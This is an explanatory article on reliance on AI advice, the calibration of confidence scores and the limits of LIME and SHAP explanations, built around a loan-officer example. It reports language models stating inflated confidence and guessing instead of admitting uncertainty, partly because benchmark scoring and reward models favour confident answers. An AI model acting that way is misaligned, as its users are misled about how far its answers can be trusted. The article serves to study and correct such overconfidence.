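# How confidence scores and simplified explanations affect reliance on AI advice

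## AI advice, overreliance and how it is measured

AI systems advise people on loans, job applications, diagnoses and bail, and they often attach a confidence score to the advice. The score is the system's own estimate of how likely its advice is to be correct, shown as a number, label or phrase. Suppose a loan officer is reviewing a small bakery's application, and the bank's software displays "Refuse" and "92% confident". The bakery's accounts look sound to her. She has a few minutes to decide whether to follow the software or overrule it.

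When people use AI advice, the AI recommends and the person decides. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) call this person a human-in-the-loop, someone who can override the system's initial recommendation. Researchers and policymakers often defend the arrangement as a safeguard because they assume the person will catch the system's mistakes. Psychologists had long studied the same arrangement between two humans, which they called a "judge–advisor system". In their experiments, people tended to give too much weight to their own first opinion, but they relied too heavily on advice when the task was hard.

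"Heuristic" has two meanings in this subject. A heuristic explanation is a simplified account of a model's output, shown on the screen in place of the full computation. Psychologists also use "heuristic" to mean a mental shortcut, a quick rule that the reader uses instead of checking, such as "it sounds sure, so it is right". The systematic error that such a rule causes is a heuristic bias. If the officer reads the heuristic explanation "92% confident" and thinks that anything above 90 must be safe, she is using a mental shortcut. The worry is that a short explanation makes the shortcut easier to take.

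A confidence score is the shortest heuristic explanation. When a language model states the score in its own output, researchers call it verbalised confidence. A feature attribution, such as those produced by LIME and SHAP, assigns each input factor a weight for its contribution to a prediction. For the bakery, it might list a short trading history and one late tax payment with their weights. An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the past. A rationale gives reasons in a few sentences of ordinary language. Experimenters have studied feature attributions and related explanations the most. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found feature-based explanations in half of them.

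### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, illustrates overreliance with a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Its definition also includes giving a decision to a system that should not make it.

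Both terms describe behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, where a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied, even if she had the expertise to act differently. They also cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had made up. If the bakery is a good risk and the loan officer refuses the loan because the software recommended it, she has overrelied too, however sceptical she felt.

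Concern about overreliance on automated advice is older than machine learning. As cockpits filled with automated aids, aviation psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and ignore contrary information. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a pilot follows a wrong directive, from errors of omission, in which the pilot misses a problem that the aid failed to flag. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never respond to such an alert that way and would only have reduced the power to idle. Clinical software improves decisions overall when doctors use it properly, but its wrong advice can also lead doctors to abandon a correct judgement.

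People can also rely on AI advice too little. As Ibrahim and colleagues recount, Parasuraman and Riley in 1997 treated misuse of automation (relying on it too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) as opposite failures. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Other experimenters have since found cases in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's. Telling users to trust the machine less would therefore prevent some overreliance but cause some underreliance, and whether users benefited overall would depend on how good the machine was.

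The loan officer needs a way to tell which recommendations to doubt, and designers hoped confidence scores would provide one. Unlike a system's overall accuracy, a confidence score varies from file to file. If recommendations marked 60% are wrong more often than those marked 97%, she can accept the 97% recommendations and use her limited time to check the others. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, and if she responds to them sensibly. Automation researchers had already noticed that confidence information could itself contribute to automation bias.

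### What the experiments count

The most direct measure of influence is the switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. An experimenter asks for the officer's decision before showing her the software's. If she says "approve" and the software's answer is "refuse", the experimenter records whether she changes her answer.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes by who was right and whether the person changed her answer. If she was right and the AI was wrong, changing her answer is overreliance and keeping it is correct self-reliance. If she was wrong and the AI was right, changing her answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. If they agreed from the start, researchers can't infer reliance, because she might have ignored the advice.

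This scheme defines overreliance more narrowly than the definition above. It excludes cases where someone starts with a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, which the broad definition counts as following bad advice. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the broad definition, ten used a narrow one that considers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and two used another variant. Overreliance rates measured under the broad definition are not comparable with those measured under the narrow one.

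To measure switching, researchers must have participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Twenty of the 22 studies included this step. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the recommendation arrives, and that people may anchor on their first answer. For the first reason, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, showed participants the recommendation without asking for an initial answer. They noted that this is common practice, especially when people label data with an AI's help. The loan officer also saw "Refuse" on her screen before she had formed a view.

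Two other measures do not require a first answer. Agreement with correct advice is the share of cases with correct AI advice in which the user's final answer matches it. Error recovery is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the user rejects it and gives the correct answer. Rejecting wrong advice always leads to the correct answer when the only options are to approve or refuse, but with more options the user can reject it and still choose another wrong answer.

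In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but hidden instructions determined its answers. On each puzzle it gave, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short rationale. Participants consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones, so they discriminated only slightly between the two. Participants typed in their own solutions, so even when they overrode a faulty answer, they may have replaced it with another wrong one. Error recovery among people who consulted the chatbot was therefore at most 20.2%.

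People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. The chatbot was wrong about half the time by design, so the average with access was roughly 51%, five percentage points higher than for people working alone. The average alone doesn't show that people did fourteen points worse when the chatbot was wrong. The two separate figures are also more useful for judging everyday use, because a real adviser would presumably err much less than half the time.

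Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system. The answers take little effort to collect, but they are easy to misread. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, and Schoeffer and colleagues argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. The officer may distrust the software and follow it anyway because the queue is long. The pilots' interviews showed that people's sincere predictions about their own behaviour can be far from what they actually do.

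Shaw and Nave's participants were more likely to follow faulty answers if they reported more trust in AI, but the link between trust and overreliance can be weak. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) measured how related to the AI participants felt, on a scale that included questions about trust. These ratings correlated with overreliance at 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and with accuracy at 0.26. Since higher ratings went with both more overreliance and more correct decisions, an experimenter could not use them to tell one from the other.

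Self-reported confidence has the same weakness. Among Shaw and Nave's participants, access to the chatbot raised confidence in their own answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, and that confidence did not reliably fall as they received more faulty answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that evaluations need to measure objective performance and error recovery as well as collect ratings of confidence and trust.

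### How reliance turns into accuracy

Agreement with correct advice and error recovery, together with the AI's own accuracy, fix how often the final decision is right. Write p for the AI's accuracy, a for agreement with correct advice and r for error recovery. Then

final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

The first term covers cases where the AI is right and the person follows it. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and the person corrects it. The final answer can be correct only in these two cases. Schoeffer and colleagues express the same relation as correct adherence plus correct overrides.

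Suppose the bank's software correctly assesses 80 of every 100 loan files, so p = 0.80. The table shows three ways an officer might use it. Overall agreement, in the fourth column, is the share of all recommendations, good and bad, that she follows.

| Officer's behaviour | a | r | Overall agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Rejects a tenth of the correct advice | 0.90 | 0.30 | 86% | 78% |
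| Rejects a twentieth of the correct advice | 0.95 | 0.30 | 90% | 82% |

The officer in the middle row catches six of the software's 20 errors but rejects eight of its 80 correct recommendations, so the bank would have done better without her. The officer in the last row catches the same six errors and rejects only four correct recommendations, so she improves on the software. In general, a person improves on the AI only if she catches more errors than she rejects correct recommendations. At p = 0.80, correct recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so losing one percentage point of agreement with correct advice cancels a gain of four points in error recovery. This ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

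The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a bank may mind a defaulted loan far more than a lost customer. It also assumes that advice is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and then p has no clear value. Most of the experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers.

How often a person follows AI advice is, by itself, a poor guide to how accurate her decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a system that is right 70% of the time and a person who follows 70% of its recommendations. Her final accuracy could be anything from 40%, if she overrides only correct advice, to 100%, if she overrides only errors. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, she can expect 58%. In that case, her expected accuracy rises the more she agrees, but it reaches the AI's 70%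 only if she always agrees. A new display could therefore raise accuracy just by making people follow the advice more often, without helping them spot errors.

Higher agreement with the AI does not by itself show success or failure, as the loan table illustrates. If the officer in the middle row stops overriding the AI, perhaps because a "92% confident" label has persuaded her, her agreement rises from 86% to 100% and her accuracy from 78% to 80%, although she now catches none of the AI's errors. If the officer in the last row does the same, agreement rises from 90% to 100% but accuracy falls from 82% to 80%.

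## How a confidence score is produced and when it misleads

The "92% confident" on the loan officer's screen could have come from any of four calculations. The software may be a classifier that outputs a probability. If it is a language model, its developers may have used the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, asked it to state a percentage, or run it several times and counted how often it gave the same answer. The numbers look identical, but they measure different things and mislead in different ways.

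### Where the number comes from

A classifier sorts cases into fixed classes, here "approve" and "refuse". It combines the figures in the bakery's file into one number, z, and converts z into a probability:

probability of "refuse" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 2.44, the probability is 0.92. In training, developers adjust the classifier until its probabilities fit the outcomes of past loans, so the 92% is in effect an estimate of how often files like this one deserved a refusal. The estimate can be badly off if the bank moves into a new region or a recession changes who repays, because the formula returns a number for any file, even one unlike those past loans. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that deep neural networks are also routinely more certain than they are accurate.

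A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to sum to one. The result for "C" measures how likely the model is to write "C" next, which is related to whether C is correct but isn't the same thing. With free-form answers, the model may split its probability between "refuse", "decline" and "turn down", so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the decision.

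Token probabilities are harder to interpret as confidence when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Michael and colleagues had planned to test whether token probabilities tracked correctness, but realised that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of "C" in its final answer mostly reflects that sentence. Many commercial providers also don't release token probabilities.

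Verbalised confidence is the easiest score to obtain because anyone can ask a model how sure it is, but the reply is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. Some of the evidence fits this view. On one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, 91.4% of the percentages that ordinary chat models stated were multiples of five, and people round in the same way. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the stated confidence of models that process both images and text changed little when researchers replaced or removed parts of the reasoning behind the answer.

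Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open-weight models how likely a given answer to a question was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models' stated confidence in the same answer was 18 percentage points higher when it appeared as their own. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 11 points. The researchers also asked about each question's four options in turn. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%, but for answers presented as the model's own they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers elicited them.

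The fourth method is to ask the same question ten times and report the share of runs that give the most common answer. This measures consistency and exposes some guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. But a model can also repeat a mistake. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in all ten runs. Both are wrong, so at least five runs gave the same wrong answer. Ten runs also cost about ten times as much as one.

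Polling several companies' models instead of one helps less than it might seem to. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found that models from six laboratories tended to fail on the same questions, though how strong this tendency was depended on how strictly the answers were marked.

The best-calibrated method varies between studies. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a variant of token probabilities called P(True). They showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct and used the probability of the token "true" as the confidence score. In ordinary chat use, P(True) was better calibrated than stated percentages for all six of their models. They asked about every option, including the three wrong ones, which is a harder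 test for a model that tends to give 90% for every answer.

### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Checking it requires many answers, so nobody can do it from the bakery's file alone.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

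ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A result of zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

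Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the system states a confidence of c, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (c − q)². The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals q, so the system minimises its expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

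Neither number isolates discrimination, a score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

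Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them, and 45 of those are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40, and 24 of those are right. The second group is perfectly calibrated, but only 75% of the first group are right, a gap of 0.15. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For the Brier score, the squared error at 90% confidence is 0.01 for each of the 45 right answers and 0.81 for each of the 15 wrong ones. At 60% confidence, it is 0.16 for each of the 24 right answers and 0.36 for each of the 16 wrong ones. The total is 22.2, or 0.222 per answer.

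The table compares this score with two alternatives for the same 100 answers. The first is always 69%, the system's overall accuracy. The second changes scores of 90% to 75% and leaves scores of 60% unchanged.

| Score shown | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| Always 69% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 75% or 60% | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original, but it is useless to an officer deciding which files to check. Its Brier score is better because overstating confidence in 60 answers adds 0.0135 to the original's score, while separating the two groups subtracts only 0.0054. Correcting 90% to 75% removes the increase and keeps the reduction. The correction doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. If an evaluation reports only ECE, a system could therefore get a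 better result by making its scores less informative.

### How well current models are calibrated

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private, so that no model could have seen them in training. There were 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, multi-step calculation, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models gave an answer and a probability, and each went through the set three times. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

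| Selected results | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the random guesser's 0.1875, although all five answered more than half of the questions correctly. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind Google's previous generation. The human result comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The question set may also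 make the models look better than they are, since a quarter of the questions are easy to recognise as unanswerable.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 somewhat older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Across six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended strongly on how difficult the questions were. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, but nearly all of them were underconfident on school science questions.

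To isolate difficulty, the researchers built a question set called LifeEval. For each question, a model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age will die, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from official mortality tables. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but much less than it should have. It averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, when the true figure was 92.0%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

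Tests show that newer models are still overconfident. Sánchez asked six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, running each question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score between 90% and 100%. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of scores. Its answers in the 90% to 100% band averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy, but only 65% of the 20 answers it scored between 80% and 89% were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, accuracy fell for all six models, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in the top band was still 98.4%. The automatic grading rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller.

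The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every problem a 50% probability.

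Even so, the scores were informative. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.71. A mathematician could sensibly have used the ratings to choose where to start, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. The design also made overconfidence more likely, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated.

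These probabilities were forecasts made before the model tried the problem. A model can also state its confidence after answering, but whether that confidence is more accurate depends on the task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was better calibrated than confidence stated before, especially in mathematics. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on logic problems was less accurate after it had solved them. Its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning are not a dependable substitute for a confidence score. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and found that admissions of uncertainty often had no relation, or a negative one, to whether the answer was right.

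The same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of about 9 percentage points in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, but 39 points on the culturally specific questions of *MSQA* (2026). Even GPT-5.2, which the benchmark's creators considered reasonably calibrated, had an ECE of 34 points on *MSQA*. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 expert-level questions, results from February 2026 put Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error at 50 points and Claude Opus 4.6's at 46, according to an encyclopedia article on the exam. The exam uses a slightly different formula, and its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, so high confidence was bound to look bad there. Still, the bank can learn very little from a vendor's low calibration error unless the test questions resembled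 loan applications.

### Why models are overconfident

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, leaves token probabilities fairly well calibrated. Most miscalibration seems to arise later, when developers train the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the pretrained and finished versions of their six models on MMLU, a standard test of factual knowledge. When used as chat assistants, the finished versions were on average about five percentage points more accurate, but their average ECE was 0.22, up from 0.06 for the pretrained versions. Most of the increase came from the later training and a small part from the chat format.

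One suspected cause is the reward model, a program that grades answers during this later training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models tend to score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. If human raters prefer confident answers, a model trained on their preferences will learn to sound confident. But later training can't fully explain the poor calibration of verbalised confidence, because ECE already ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 when the researchers asked the pretrained versions to state a percentage.

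Grading adds to the problem because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and *Humanity's Last Exam* among those that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Under this scoring, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model should always guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for such benchmarks keep their models guessing when uncertain, like students bluffing in an exam.

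A model can therefore be good at recalling facts but poor at declining to answer when it would be wrong. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release of Claude Fable 5, notes that the model ranked first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a companion measure of how often models respond that they don't know or decline to answer, instead of answering wrongly.

Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess, but their account explains less directly why models attach 95% to the guess. Ordinary benchmarks don't score stated confidence, so they neither reward nor punish an inflated percentage. Pretraining also explains errors better than it explains overconfidence. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to learn from a single mention. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth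 of birthdays wrong. A model could make all those errors and still be well calibrated if its confidence in those answers was low.

Hard questions produce some overconfidence even without a bias towards sounding sure. Michael and colleagues point out that human confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds too weakly to how hard a question is. Accuracy therefore drops faster than confidence as questions get harder, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. The LifeEval results show the same pattern, and they suggest that a system tested on routine cases will be most overconfident on unusual ones, where an officer most needs a warning.

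### Correcting the scores

Recalibration adjusts scores after training, using cases with known answers that the developers kept out of the training data. The simplest widely used method is temperature scaling. The developer divides z by a constant T, the temperature, before converting it into a probability, and chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit the held-out cases. A T above 1 moves probabilities closer to 0.5.

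In the worked example, if every question had two possible answers, a score of 90% would correspond to z = 2.20. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.10, which lowers the score to 75% and matches the accuracy of those answers. But the same T also lowers the 60% scores, which were already accurate, to 55%. ECE therefore falls from 0.09 to 0.02 rather than to zero. A developer who chose T to fit both groups would choose a value slightly below 2.

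Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores in this example, so it can't improve discrimination. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, on questions that invite common misconceptions. A correction labelled "TS", the usual abbreviation for temperature scaling, reduced ECE from 0.386 to 0.154 but left AUROC at 0.794.

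To recalibrate its software, the bank also needs to know which recommendations were right, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The finding about ownership leads to an easier fix for language models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence score. This lowered the average ECE of stated percentages on MMLU by 0.18 without retraining, though most of the models were still less well calibrated than a careful user would want.

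Developers can also train a model to state better percentages. One method, RLCR, gives each response a reward of z − (c − z)², where z is here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty, which is 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90% confidence but only 0.01 for one at 10%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training made most of the model's remaining errors low-confidence ones, as intended.

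Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards for the responses it produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 30% has almost no chance to learn when 30% would have been right.

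Their remedy is to first train the model on examples that cover the whole confidence scale. They sampled 50 responses from the model for each mathematics problem and set each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and 100% if the response was correct, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model solved a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, its correct responses received a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The model learned confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it would not imitate its own mistakes.

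On mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B started with an ECE of 0.34. RLCR alone reduced it to 0.14, while RLCR after the preliminary round reduced it to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86. On general reasoning questions outside the training domain, the two steps together cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.18, still about twice the level reached in mathematics, and raised AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.71. On these questions, the preliminary round alone made the model's percentages more modest overall and improved calibration, but it lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, making the percentages slightly less useful for picking out errors.

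## What a score or a short explanation leaves out

Two loan files can have the same well-calibrated score of 92% and still require different decisions. The score is an average over many files, and it reduces everything the software computed about each file to one number. A list of factors or a written reason restores some of the detail, but each is also a simplification and can mislead in its own way.

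### What one number hides

Suppose the software also writes a summary of the bakery's accounts, containing ten factual claims, and labels it "95% confident". If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors in different claims are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Suppose an AI tool labels a summary of ten claims "95% confident". If the 95% applies to each claim and errors are independent, the summary has about a 40% chance of containing a mistake. If it applies to the summary as a whole, that chance is 5%, and each claim must be about 99.5% likely to be right. Users can't tell from the label which meaning the developers intended, and they differ in which they assume.

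The chance of a flawless summary also depends on whether errors in the claims are independent. If all ten claims came from one scanned page, they might be right or wrong together, and that chance would be close to 95% whether the score applied to each claim or to the whole summary. If no summary ever contained more than one mistake, claims that were each 95% reliable would produce a flawless summary only half the time. The officer doesn't learn which claim to check in any of these cases.

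A low score can also have different causes. The score might be only 60% because bakeries with accounts like these default four times in ten. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Rereading the file won't reduce it, so the officer would do better to decide based on the odds. The score might also be low because the training data included too few bakeries or because last year's accounts are missing. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The officer can reduce it by asking for the accounts or consulting a colleague who knows the trade.

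A confidence score that is calibrated on test data can still be wrong for particular kinds of cases. Suppose half of the recommendations marked 90% concern established customers and are right 98% of the time, while the other half concern new businesses and are right 82% of the time. The score is calibrated overall, but it is too low for established customers and too high for new businesses.

Even the test result may not hold in real use. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test posts. It relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word has nothing to do with religion, so the classifier would have done worse on posts from elsewhere. This problem could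 not be seen from the accuracy figure, but it was obvious from a list of the most influential words.

A score also leaves out the cost of being wrong. Say a repaid loan earns the bank $2,000 and a default costs it $20,000. If the software recommends approval with 88% confidence, the expected result of lending is

0.88 × 2,000 − 0.12 × 20,000 = −$640

The bank should refuse the loan, even though the borrower will probably repay and the recommendation to approve is probably right in that sense. At these prices, lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above about 91%.

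### How LIME and SHAP assign credit

A feature attribution shows which inputs mattered to a model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe such an explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original. A simple model can serve as its own explanation, but nobody could follow the full computation of a deep neural network.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, builds its approximation around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the bakery's file, runs the bank's model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear model, which multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results, by minimising

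Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the bank model's output for copy z and g(z) is the simple model's. A limit on the number of factors keeps the list short. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor sees a prediction of flu with "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against. The weights describe the model's behaviour only for cases similar to that patient's. If its behaviour is complicated even there, no linear model will fit well, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

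SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a baseline in which none of the applicant's factors are filled in, adds them one at a time and records how much each changes the output. Because the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. With M factors, the credit for factor i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

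S is a set of factors already added, and v(S) is the model's output with only those factors filled in. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The credits always add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to divide the credit that has this property, gives absent factors no credit, and never lowers a factor's credit when its contribution to the output grows.

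Now suppose the bank refuses a loan (an output of 1) only if income is low and credit history is short. The bakery's owner has both problems, and the baseline applicant has neither. Adding low income first leaves the output at 0, and then adding short history raises it to 1, so short history is assigned the full increase. In the reverse order, low income is assigned the full increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor 0.5.

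A reader might conclude that fixing one factor would halve the problem. In fact, fixing either one removes the refusal entirely. Two other rules produce exactly the same credits:

| Rule | Credit for each factor | Output after fixing one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if both problems are present | 0.5 | 0 (approve) |
| Add 0.5 to a risk score for each problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuse if either problem is present | 0.5 | 1 (refuse) |

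The difference matters to the loan officer as well as to the applicant. Suppose she knows that the bakery's credit history looks short only because the owner recently changed banks. Under the first rule, correcting the entry removes all grounds for refusal. Under the third, the low income is still enough to refuse. She can't tell from the two 0.5s which rule the software uses.

The credits also depend on the baseline. SHAP usually fills in missing factors from a sample of past applicants. If half of them had low incomes, a quarter had short histories, and the two were independent, SHAP would give income a credit of 0.31 and history 0.56 under the first rule. History gets more credit because short histories are rarer in the sample, even though the rule treats both factors alike.

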